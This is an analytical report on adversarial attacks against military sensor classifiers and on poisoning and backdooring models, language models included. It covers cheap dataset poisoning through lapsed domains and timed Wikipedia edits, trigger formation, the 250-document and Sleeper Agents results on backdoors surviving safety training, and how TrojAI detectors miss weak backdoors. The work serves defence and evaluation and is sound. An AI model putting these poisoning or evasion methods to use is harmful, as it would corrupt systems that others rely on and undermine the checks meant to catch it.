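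How many pixels wide a patch appears depends on the lens as much as the height. A surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet carries a much longer lens than a small drone, and if it zooms in until each pixel covers 2 centimetres, a one-metre patch is 50 pixels wide again. RAND's argument is therefore strongest for wide searches with coarse images and weaker when an operator zooms in to identify a vehicle, although a person is then already looking at the picture.

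### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that even if Red could put a patch on a moving vehicle and it worked 99 per cent of the time, Blue's model would still identify the vehicle correctly once every 3.3 seconds of video. Good software could build an accurate track from those identifications.

The number is right if the camera records 30 frames a second and each frame is an independent trial. The model then finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average, and 100 frames last 3.3 seconds. But consecutive frames are nearly identical. The drone moves very little in a thirtieth of a second, so the angle, distance and light stay almost the same, and a patch that worked in one frame will probably work in the next. In general, if the outcome stays the same for b seconds at a time and the attack succeeds with probability q, the average wait for a detection is

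b / (1 − q)

With b = 1/30 and q = 0.99, this gives RAND's 3.3 seconds. If each outcome lasts one second, the wait is 100 seconds. A vehicle driving at 10 metres a second covers 33 metres in 3.3 seconds and a kilometre in 100 seconds. Its chance of crossing open ground for a minute undetected is practically zero if frames are independent, but about 55 per cent if each outcome lasts a second.

The model is right in 1 per cent of frames whether or not outcomes persist from one frame to the next. When they persist, the correct detections arrive in bursts of about 30, which a tracking program will readily accept. Single detections several seconds apart are harder to use, because the program has to tell them from false alarms. RAND's calculation therefore overstates how quickly Blue would find the vehicle, but it may understate how useful a detection would be.

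None of these studies gives a figure for how long failures last. Shrestha and colleagues treated repeated views of one parked vehicle as related when they calculated their margins of error. The effect of height in their simulation also suggests that success depends on conditions that change slowly. Anyone with footage like RAND's could find out how long failures last by counting how many frames in a row the model misses the vehicle.

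RAND's practical conclusion still holds because no physical trial came close to 99 per cent. The highest rate in the table was 69 per cent, at the lowest heights. Even at that rate, with each outcome lasting a full second, Blue would wait only about three seconds on average for a detection.

### Low-flying drones

RAND compared its flights with surveillance from 25,000 feet at a distance of about 250 kilometres. A drone that recognises targets on board and flies into them differs in ways that mostly help the side hiding the vehicle. The drone comes close enough for the pattern to fill many pixels, and there may be no analyst to notice that something is wrong. It also has little time to recognise the target. If it covers its last 60 metres at 20 metres a second, it has three seconds, or 90 frames at 30 frames a second. If the pattern fooled it in 99 per cent of frames and each frame were independent,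 the drone would have a 60 per cent chance of at least one correct detection. If each success or failure instead lasted a second, the chance would be 3 per cent.

Red may also be able to recover the model from a crashed drone, and the patch does not have to be enormous. Poster-sized sheets worked on moving cars from 40 metres in Du and colleagues' street trial, although Zhang and colleagues thought it infeasible for a moving vehicle to carry patches on its roof.

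A roof patch is less effective against a drone that comes in at a slant, as attacking drones often do, because the patch looks narrow from that angle. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the patch's success rate fell from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to 7 per cent at 30 to 40 degrees and zero beyond 60. They had computed the patch for overhead views. The side hiding the vehicle could design another for slanted views or cover the vehicle's sides, but would need patterns that work from several directions. The drone may also have locked on from further away, where the patch has no effect, and its guidance could hold the vehicle's last known position through a few missed frames.

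Whether a patch fools a drone depends mainly on the kind of model the drone carries. The 69 per cent success rate at low height came from a segmentation model whose weights the attackers knew. The patch had little effect at any angle on the four object detectors in the same study, and the detector the attackers had targeted missed about as many vehicles when an ordinary printed design replaced the patch. RAND's reassurance therefore does not extend to low-flying drones, but there is also little evidence that patches would defeat them. A useful trial would fly a drone running its own model towards a full-size vehicle along realistic approach paths, first with a computed patch on the vehicle and then with a plain sheet of the same size.

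## Deceiving radar, infrared and radio classifiers

A painted pattern affects only a sensor that records colour. Synthetic aperture radar records the echoes of its own pulses, an infrared camera records the heat that surfaces radiate, and a radio receiver records a waveform. An attacker therefore has to add or cancel echoes, change how warm a surface appears, or transmit a signal that still fools the model after travelling through the air. Researchers have tried such attacks on real infrared cameras but have so far only simulated them against airborne radar that recognises targets.

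### Reflectors on a vehicle

A corner reflector consists of three metal plates at right angles, which send a radar pulse back the way it came. It is cheap and portable. If the plates are square with edges of length a, and the radar's wavelength is λ, the reflector's echo area (a measure of how large it looks to the radar) is at most

A = 12πa⁴ / λ²

A reflector with plates one foot wide has a radar cross-section of about 520 square metres at a wavelength of 2.5 centimetres, close to the 500 that Zhang and colleagues quote in their RAND report. Doubling the width of the plates makes the echo 16 times as strong. Distance weakens the reflector's echo and the vehicle's echo by the same factor, so a reflector, unlike a patch, doesn't have to be larger to work against a more distant sensor.

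Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors in simulation. They used MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle that US defence agencies produced in the 1990s. The vehicles were pasted into larger radar landscapes. After training a detector on these scenes, they calculated the echo of a one-foot reflector and added it to the centre of each vehicle. Mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random over the scene had no effect. When the researchers retrained the model to find vehicles with a reflector on them, it scored 56 per cent.

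Blue can retrain in this way before any attack, because a simulation can supply the examples, though it would also want to know how the retrained model performs when there are no reflectors. But RAND retrained against only one reflector, of one size and in one place. Its researchers expect that a large enough reflector could blot out the scene, and retraining cannot recover an echo that the image no longer contains. That glare would also defeat a human analyst, but ordinary software could easily spot it, and Blue might send a camera for a closer look. The researchers concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide something and that, leaving aside attacks on the image files, machine learning adds no weakness to radar that an opponent would exploit in practice.

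RAND used brute force to find the best positions for three reflectors in a few images, and found that they worked best crowded around a single vehicle. In *SAIPAS*, a study with US Air Force funding, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) sought a layout that would fool a classifier from any direction, since the side hiding a vehicle rarely knows where the radar will fly. They used four 30-centimetre reflectors, each covering a 90-degree range of directions. Their program simulates the reflectors' echoes, forms a radar image from them and adds it to MSTAR images of the vehicle. It then searches for the positions and angles that most increase the classifier's loss, averaged over many views.

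The four reflectors fooled the classifier on 69.1 per cent of the images it had got right without them. Eight reflectors raised the rate to 82.2 per cent, and three lowered it to 40.7 per cent. When the attacker knew the exact viewing angle, a single reflector fooled it 99.2 per cent of the time. Four reflectors in random positions fooled it 7.4 per cent of the time.

The last comparison probably overstates the benefit of computing the reflectors' positions. The program could place reflectors anywhere in the scene, and random positions drawn from the same range would often land on open ground. In the one layout the paper prints in full, all four computed reflectors are within about 3.5 metres of the vehicle's centre. RAND put its reflectors on the vehicle without computing exact positions, and they still lowered the detector's score by 25 points. A fairer control would place reflectors at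 random on the vehicle.

It is also unclear how much the attack helps the vehicle. It counts as a success if the classifier picks any of the other nine types, and eight of the ten types in MSTAR are combat vehicles. An analyst who sees a tank labelled as a self-propelled gun would still look at it. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which distorts radar images digitally, reports that radar classifiers give more weight to the background than to the target. Lemeire and colleagues mention that all MSTAR images of a given vehicle type show the same piece of ground. A model could therefore score 99 per cent partly by recognising the field, and an attack that fools it may not work against a model trained on images of tanks in many places.

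According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a synthetic aperture radar system. Their simulation does not account for echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull, or for parts of the vehicle that block a reflector from view. Reflectors at the computed positions might obstruct a turret or a sight, and the crew would have to realign them whenever the vehicle moved.

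### Cancelling an echo

Reflectors make a vehicle brighter on radar, which attracts attention. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) instead dimmed ships in radar images. Their program computes a pattern and subtracts it from the ship's brightness, within limits that keep the result looking natural. On 100 test images, the detector's mean average precision fell from 97.9 to 37.2 per cent. The share of ships it missed rose from 4 to 41 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0.04 to about one per image. The best rival patch lowered mean average precision only to 64 per cent, but the researchers placed the rival patches at random and their own directly on the ships.

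All of this happened in image files. Zhang, Qin and Wang envisage a transmitter near the ship whose signal combines with the ship's echo to produce the dimmer image, but they did not build one. To dim the echo, the transmitted wave's peaks must line up with the echo's troughs. If the wave is as strong as the echo but misaligned by a sixth of a wavelength, the combined signal is as strong as the original echo, and a larger error makes the ship brighter. At a typical wavelength of 3 centimetres, that limit is 5 millimetres. The transmitter would have to stay within it while both the radar and the ship moved.

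RAND argues that a transmitter that tracks the radar this accurately can insert false echoes or hide objects from people as well as software, so its owner has no reason to use a pattern that fools only the model.

Some studies come closer to testing attacks on real hardware, but only at short range. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) used laboratory measurements of ten objects from a small radar on a sliding stage, with a second radar as the hostile transmitter. It then used these data to simulate attacks that hid the real object or replaced it with a false one. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, lists a 2023 attack on car radar that used metal-foil objects. Neither setting resembles imaging a vehicle from an aircraft or satellite many kilometres away.

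### Heat and emissivity

A thermal camera measures the radiation that leaves a surface. Some of it depends on the surface's temperature T, and the rest is reflected from the surroundings, which have temperature Tₛ:

M = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σTₛ⁴

Here σ is a physical constant. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is close to 1 for paint and skin and close to 0 for polished metal. An attacker can change T with heaters or cold packs, or change ε with a different material.

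A panel at 27 °C that reflects a cold sky at −23 °C looks to a thermal camera like a surface at about 23 °C if its emissivity is 0.9, but like one at −5 °C if its emissivity is 0.3. If the surroundings are also at 27 °C, the panel appears to be at 27 °C whatever its emissivity. A low-emissivity panel should therefore lower the apparent temperature much more on a roof under a clear sky than on a vehicle's side, which mostly reflects warm ground and trees.

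Infrared images also limit the patterns an attacker can use, because they have a single channel of brightness and usually low resolution, and heat spreads through materials and blurs sharp edges. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, therefore used a few smooth, curved patches that people wear as cold packs. Their program needs no access to the detector's weights. It tries many layouts, reads the detector's confidence for each one and moves the layouts towards the best found so far, while simulating wrinkled clothing and changes in scale. The resulting pattern is the same for every wearer and succeeded in 92.59 per cent of physical tests against pedestrian detectors.

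In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at China's National University of Defense Technology built a panel of 24 cells that changes with its surroundings. A voltage switches the emissivity of each cell. Fixed patterns hid the target in an average of 76.55 per cent of physical tests. Switching between patterns to suit wild or urban backgrounds hid it in up to 91.55 per cent, though this figure is a best result rather than an average.

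These are the strongest physical results for any of the sensors in this section, and a defence university produced one of them with battlefield use in mind. But both teams designed their patterns to fool person detectors, and a vehicle with a hot engine and exhaust is harder to disguise. Cold packs also warm up, and the reported rates do not show how well a plain cold sheet of the same size would have worked.

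### Altered voices

In RAND's scenario, Red distorts its speech to fool two models, one that identifies the speaker and one that transcribes the words. The scenario excludes encryption, which would hide the content anyway, so it applies only to an opponent who communicates without it.

Zhang and colleagues used a well-known white-box attack that adds faint, computed noise to a recording. They recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating", and a speech recogniser transcribed the altered version as "continue forward", though people heard no difference. They then compared this attack with three crude ones on a model that identifies speakers, using Mandarin recordings of 100 people.

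| What Red does to the recording | Average accuracy of speaker identification |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% |
| Lowers the volume | 75% |
| Adds computed noise | 70% |
| Adds ordinary static | 56% |
| Reduces the sampling rate | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate of a digital recording (the number of measurements per second) by 10 per cent seriously degraded identification, but listeners did not notice the change.

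The crude methods clearly worked better than the computed noise, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers had computed the noise to fool a transcription model and then used it against a speaker-identification model. Noise computed for speaker identification would presumably have done better. Still, static did more damage than the computed noise, and it occurs on any radio link, so Blue's model would have had trouble with real intercepts even if Red had done nothing.

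The computed noise also did not survive being played into a microphone and sent by radio, so the attack failed. In another trial with a small radio set, the received audio was so noisy that transcription failed even for unaltered clips. Zhang and colleagues cite a newer method, FAKEBOB, that needs only the model's answers and succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of over-the-air tests. They add that many such experiments put the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room.

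Blue can easily counter the most effective crude method by converting every recording to the same low sampling rate before the model processes it, or by training the model on many rates. The computed noise is harder to detect, an advantage that the accuracy figures don't measure. When RAND plotted the recordings by their statistical properties, those altered by the three crude methods formed separate clusters, which Blue could flag as tampering, while those with computed noise were much harder to tell apart from normal speech.

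### Waveforms that survive the channel

On a computer, attacking a modulation classifier, which names the way a radio signal carries information, looks much like attacking an image. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* is typical: the 2025 paper describes adding a small perturbation δ to the signal x, which a program computes with the fast gradient sign method or a stronger relative of it. If a separate transmitter sends δ, however, the receiver gets

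y = h₁x + h₂δ + noise

The factors h₁ and h₂ describe how much each path through the air weakens its signal and shifts its phase, or position in its cycle. If the attacker misjudges the relative phase by an angle φ, the attack's effect on the classifier's loss is multiplied, to a first approximation, by cos φ. An error of 60 degrees halves the effect, and one of 90 degrees removes it. Beyond 90 degrees, the attack makes the classifier more likely to be right. At 3 gigahertz, moving the attacking antenna 2.5 centimetres along the line to the receiver shifts the phase by 90 degrees.

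An attacker who cannot measure both paths has to compute a waveform that works for many phases, which makes it weaker for any one of them. This problem mostly disappears if a transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal, because the signal and the perturbation then take the same path. A unit could use this to hide its type of signal from an eavesdropper, but its own receivers would have to handle the distortion. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) cites several attacks that account for the channel or work over the air, including one on systems that use Wi-Fi signals as fingerprints.

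The newer results that look military are simulated. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) attacks the classifiers that a radar uses to identify the type of jamming it faces. Real engagement data are secret, so the researchers generated their own signals. Before the attack, every classifier scored above 98 per cent and six scored exactly 100 per cent, which suggests that the signals were much cleaner than those a radar would meet in war. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) plants a backdoor in a signal classifier, also in simulation.

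Researchers have tested deception attacks in the laboratory on Wi-Fi sensing, which infers people's movements from changes in radio reflections. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) describes an attacker who uses a metasurface, a flat panel whose elements switch how they reflect radio waves, to add a false path to the channel. The researchers measured 150,800 panel settings for each combination of distance and angle, and also experimented with an ordinary router. Their panel stood 20 centimetres from the transmitting antennas, and few opponents could get that close to a military transmitter. In another laboratory test, *The Battle of Metasurfaces* (2025), the defender noticed such an attack because the panel changed the signal in abrupt steps, whereas human movement changes it smoothly. The defender then used a second panel to counter the first.

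### Several sensors at once

Combining sensors helps against an attack that works on only one of them, but the software that combines their detections can undo the benefit, as in the Uber crash that Zhang and colleagues cite. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. On the evening of 18 March 2018, it hit a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The system as a whole first picked up something 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the camera did not detect her until two seconds before it.

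In those 5.6 seconds the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Its categories were vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and "other". Each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. It also assumed that anything labelled "other" was standing still. It therefore never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

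A rough calculation shows how much losing the position history could affect speed estimates. Six changes divide 5.6 seconds into seven stretches averaging 0.8 seconds. If each measured position is accurate to half a metre, two positions 0.8 seconds apart give a speed with an error of about 0.9 metres a second, more than half of walking pace. With two positions 5.6 seconds apart, the error is about 0.13 metres a second. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. US accident investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

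An attacker could exploit the same flaw by making an object's label keep changing, without hiding the object. The radar attacks that make a classifier mistake one type of vehicle for another do little harm if an analyst sees every detection, but could do a lot if the software drops a track whenever the label changes or requires two sensors to agree on the type. Zhang and colleagues advise keeping a running model of every object in the scene and matching each new detection to it by position, regardless of label.

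Their 2022 claim that adversarial attacks were limited to a single kind of sensor was already out of date. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes a 2021 experiment by Cao and colleagues in which 3D-printed objects fooled a car's camera and lidar together and evaded every detector they tested that combined the two sensors. In 2024 Li and colleagues designed a single object to fool camera, lidar and radar. Pairing a camera with an infrared sensor doesn't prevent such attacks either. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a coloured patch for cars that works on both, because different colours absorb different amounts of heat. In outdoor tests, the detectors' confidence scores for the patched car stayed below 0.5 over a range of distances and angles. The patch presumably depends on sunlight, so it should fade from the infrared image at night.

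Attacking one sensor is sometimes enough to deceive a system that combines several. In 2022 Hallyburton and colleagues sent false laser returns to a lidar and defeated eight perception programs, including some that also used a camera. A camera measures direction well but distance badly, so false points placed along the line of sight to a real car match the image, and the camera appears to confirm the false object.

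Many tests of fused systems miss such coordinated attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, tests attacks on the camera or the radar, but not both together. A military buyer would need to test combined attacks and check what the sensors have in common. The shape of a nearby object affects a car's camera, lidar and radar alike. The camera, imaging radar and speech intercepts in RAND's scenario share much less, and none of these studies defeats all three with one device. But Red can counter each separately by putting a net over the vehicle to block the camera, parking it behind a building in the radar's shadow and keeping its radios off.

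## Poisoned training data and compromised models

An attacker who corrupts what a model learns puts in most of the effort once, before the model enters service, whereas a painted vehicle or a hostile transmitter has to fool the sensor again on every flight. The attacker may never need to see the model's weights, but does need a way to alter the training data, the labels or the model file.

### From collection to updates

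A vehicle detector for drone footage learns partly from the military's own images, and the enemy controls much of what appears in them. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov, citing an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives the example of an adversary manipulating how its vehicles look in training images.

Engineers often add public images to training data, and outsiders can tamper with these cheaply. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, explains how. Many public datasets are lists of web addresses for images hosted on other people's sites. When a site's domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and serve different images to the next person who downloads the dataset. Buying enough domains for effective poisoning often costs about $1,000, and for one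 dataset as little as $60. Attackers can also poison Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times, by making an edit just before a snapshot so that it is copied before anyone corrects it. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way.

People then label the images, and they need no technical skill to do damage. One of Grosse and colleagues' surveys, for example, found workers who had sabotaged their company's labels.

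Most teams download pretrained weights, which someone else has produced from general data, and fine-tune them, meaning they continue the training on their own examples. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, and that similar files were still turning up a year later. These files contained ordinary malware that ran when a user loaded the model. A model's supplier can also alter its weights directly.

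Engineers usually compress a model to fit it onto a drone's small computer, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. Smith and Ingram cite experiments, some of them on object detectors, in which compression activated the hidden behaviour. The full-size model could therefore pass every test while the compressed copy misbehaves on the drone, so testers need to examine the compressed copy.

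Every update gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data or compromise the model. RAND's researchers expect the defender to retrain its model on attacks it has discovered, but that means training on scenes the attacker has staged. The NSA guidance is to repeat verification whenever new data or user feedback goes into a model.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a class

A model with only two inputs shows how a backdoor forms. Let x₁ describe a vehicle's shape, with +1 for a tank and −1 for a truck. Let x₂ be 1 if the vehicle has a yellow square on it and 0 if it doesn't. The model computes

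s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and reports "tank" if s is positive and "truck" if it is negative. Training aims for a score of +1 on images labelled "tank" and −1 on images labelled "truck". In ordinary images no vehicle has a yellow square, so training settles at w₁ = 1 and leaves w₂ at 0, because changing w₂ would not affect any score.

The attacker now adds images of tanks with yellow squares and labels them "truck". The first one scores +1 when its label calls for −1, an error of 2. If each training step moves a weight by a tenth of the error, w₂ falls by 0.2. The step also lowers w₁, but the many ordinary images soon push it back to 1. After n poisoned images,

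w₂ = −2(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

After seven, w₂ is about −1.04. A tank with a yellow square then scores −0.04, so the model classifies it as a truck. Vehicles without the square still get the right scores, so a test on ordinary images doesn't reveal the problem.

The formula does not include the number of clean images because they never change w₂. Seven poisoned images are therefore enough whether the training set has a thousand clean images or a million. This is only roughly true of real networks, where many features share the same weights.

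The attacker may not have to edit an image. If 20 tanks in the training set already carry a log on the hull, and a labeller marks all 20 as trucks, the log becomes the trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, call this a semantic backdoor. The same 20 wrong labels scattered at random over thousands of tanks would do little harm, because the correct labels would outweigh them.

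The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists backdoors that make an object detector overlook an object or report one that isn't there. The trigger for such a backdoor would probably work better against overhead cameras than a computed patch does. The patches that hid vehicles in simulation depended on patterns that blur with distance, whereas a trigger can be anything the model can learn to recognise, such as a plain coloured panel, as long as it is large enough for the camera to pick up.

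Researchers have planted backdoors in satellite image classifiers. According to *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), the first such study added relabelled images with triggers to two public datasets, one of land use and one of road quality, and trained a standard network on them. The survey concludes that backdoors seriously threaten such classifiers, but both datasets are civilian, and neither task is much like finding a small vehicle in a large scene. The survey also describes a method that filters the fine detail out of a trigger image so that people can't see the poison. Someone checking the dataset would miss it, but an invisible digital pattern would be hard to reproduce on a real vehicle.

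### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who checks the labels could notice a tank marked as a truck. Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs!*, showed how to poison a classifier without a single wrong label. Suppose the attacker wants the finished model to call one particular image t, which shows a launcher, a truck. They start from an ordinary photograph b of a truck and search for the image x that minimises

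‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the network's internal description of the image x, the list of numbers it computes just before it chooses a class. The first term makes this description resemble that of the launcher. The second keeps x looking like the original photograph to a person, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A labeller sees a truck and labels it "truck". Training on that label teaches the network to classify images with this internal description as trucks, including the launcher image.

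The attacker needs a good copy of the network to calculate f. The method also targets one chosen image, but a drone would photograph the launcher from a different angle each time. The method therefore seems better suited to fooling a model that processes files than one that monitors a landscape.

Red can also create correctly labelled poison by staging trucks with yellow squares for Blue's cameras, but the trucks have to be hard to recognise. The two-input model already scores undisguised trucks correctly, so images of them produce no error and leave w₂ unchanged. If Red disguises the trucks to look half like tanks (x₁ = 0.5), and Blue's analysts still label them correctly from other intelligence, w₂ moves towards −1.5. After 11 such images, the model classifies a real tank with a yellow square as a truck. For this to work, the disguise would have to fool the model but not the analysts, and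 Blue would have to add the images to its training set.

### The 250-document study

Language models learn mostly from public web text, which anybody can add to. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

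The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random places. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

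According to Anthropic's own account, the trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers tested this by giving each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

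The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200, but it did not work reliably at any size with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1 per cent, a share used in earlier work, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues got similar results in two further experiments. They trained an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German when given a trigger, and the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference to the attack's success.

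The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, and leading commercial models are much larger, so ExecutiveGov overstated the results when it told its readers that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size". An analyst who sees the gibberish will also stop using the model. An enemy would gain more from a model that plays down troop movements whenever a report mentions a certain town. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same number of documents would be enough for more complex behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

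The researchers also put the poison into the training text themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get it past the developer's collection and filtering. Anthropic considers this the greater obstacle, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could make that page longer.

### Surviving further training

After this first stage of training, developers fine-tune commercial models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this fine-tuning. In the German experiment, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

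Earlier experiments suggest that some backdoors do survive. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which Reese and colleagues summarise, researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of a model's training text and then put the model through standard fine-tuning. Three of the four planted behaviours measurably survived: writing gibberish, repeating a false belief and revealing confidential prompts. The fourth, switching off the model's refusals, lasted less well. Of these, the false belief matters most for a model that advises commanders, because the model's answers would still look normal.

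In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the model against prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. The researchers planted the backdoor after the first stage of training, so their result is more relevant to the threat from a dishonest supplier or an insider than to the threat from strangers who post poisoned web pages. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on persistence inconclusive.

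### Scanning finished models

A buyer who can't inspect the training data can still examine the model. In 2020, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began a programme called TrojAI to find out how well this works. In each round, NIST built a set of clean and backdoored models and ran competing teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds added object detectors, malware filters and language models.

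According to Reese and colleagues, the teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but works best on small models and when the tester has similar models known to be clean or poisoned. Trigger inversion takes much more computing but was arguably more successful. For each pair of classes, a program computes the smallest pattern that makes the model mistake one class for the other, much as an attacker computes an adversarial patch. In a backdoored model, one of these patterns may be suspiciously small, because the trigger gives the model a shortcut.

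The teams measured success by how often a program rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. In the harder of two rounds on object detectors, the best program, ODSCAN, scored 0.926. A program with that score might catch 85 per cent of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 15 per cent of clean ones. About half the models ODSCAN's developers tested were backdoored, but a ministry would expect far fewer. At those rates, if one of a ministry's 200 models had a backdoor, the program would flag about 30 clean models and have a 15 per cent chance of missing the backdoored one.

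Many of the false alarms come from weaknesses that models develop on their own. A computed patch can fool an unpoisoned object detector more than half the time. The triggers that ODSCAN reconstructs from backdoored models often work only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, so these weaknesses are difficult to tell apart from backdoors. An enemy could exploit either, so a false alarm of this kind may still show the buyer a weakness worth fixing.

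In one round on language models, four teams scored a perfect 1 at detecting backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier round on question-answering models, less reliable backdoors typically lowered the score by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few to show how serious the problem is, but an attacker may be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time, especially if the model will see the trigger often.

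The winning detector for language models, BAIT, looks for a fixed sentence that the backdoor makes the model produce. A backdoor that only slants an assessment has no such sentence. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem despite the perfect scores, and they list models with more than 7 billion weights among the gaps in their work. They also found that techniques developed for images often fail on text, and that teams tuned their detectors heavily to each round.

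Removing a backdoor is harder than detecting it. One team retrained language models using the triggers it had reconstructed, which cut the backdoors' success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent, or about one attempt in 17. TrojAI found no method that could guarantee complete removal.

### Records, signatures and assurances

The NSA guidance, which the agency calls "critically relevant" to organisations within the Department of Defense and its suppliers, focuses on keeping poisoned data out of training sets. It recommends recording the source of every piece of data in a log that nobody can rewrite, and having each person who changes the data digitally sign the new version. It also advises dataset publishers to attach a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and discard the file if the codes don't match. If stored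 data fails such a check before a training run, the guidance recommends aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

Checking hashes would stop an attacker who buys a lapsed web address and swaps the pictures. Hashes can't show whether the original picture was trustworthy, and an insider can put a valid signature on a false label. Signatures would still help after an attack, because investigators could trace every item from the same source. The guidance says that people will struggle to spot subtle edits and that nobody can yet prescribe a precise way to filter text from the open web. It advises organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it.

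The guidance also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, so that the model "forgets" the poison. Five months later, Souly and colleagues published results that cast doubt on this advice, at least for language models. Using a hundred times as much clean data barely weakened their fine-tuning attack. Training on clean data after the poisoning seems more promising, though its effect was gradual and uneven.

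The guidance also explains how to distinguish an attack from data drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. It says that slow changes in performance are more likely to be drift and that abrupt ones probably indicate an attack. This may help detect crude poisoning, but a backdoor doesn't change performance until its trigger appears in the model's input.

### Commercial models and classified data

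The Department of Defense now offers its staff commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, according to ExecutiveGov. The department did not collect the text these models were trained on. The NSA guidance advises buyers to ask developers to describe their data sources and certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate would not cover poisoning that the developer had failed to detect. The guidance is not binding, so developers would have to provide the certificate only if a contract or procurement law required it.

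A buyer might also want to scan the model, but many of TrojAI's detectors need its weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download their weights, but anyone can also modify them and upload the altered model under a similar name, as researchers demonstrated with a tampered model called PoisonGPT.

Training on classified data keeps outsiders away from that stage of training. Poison would also be easier to notice in a small collection, since 250 bad documents are 2.5 per cent of a set of 10,000. But classification limits who can check the data, and it leaves insiders with the best access. If a ministry fine-tunes a commercial model on its secrets, any backdoor from the original training may remain. According to the NSA guidance, attackers can also reconstruct details of the training data by studying a model's outputs,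 so a ministry would have to protect the model about as carefully as the secrets. That makes it harder to send the model to outside experts for scanning.

### Known cases

Attackers have already tried to corrupt civilian systems. Reese and colleagues mention people who tried to weaken Gmail's spam filter by gradually shifting what it treated as spam. They also cite a report that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged a model's training by tampering with code. ExecutiveGov describes a network of pro-Russian websites, known as Pravda, that tried to get chatbots to repeat propaganda. Researchers later found popular chatbots citing its pages, though chatbots can also find such pages by searching the web, even if their training data wasn't poisoned.

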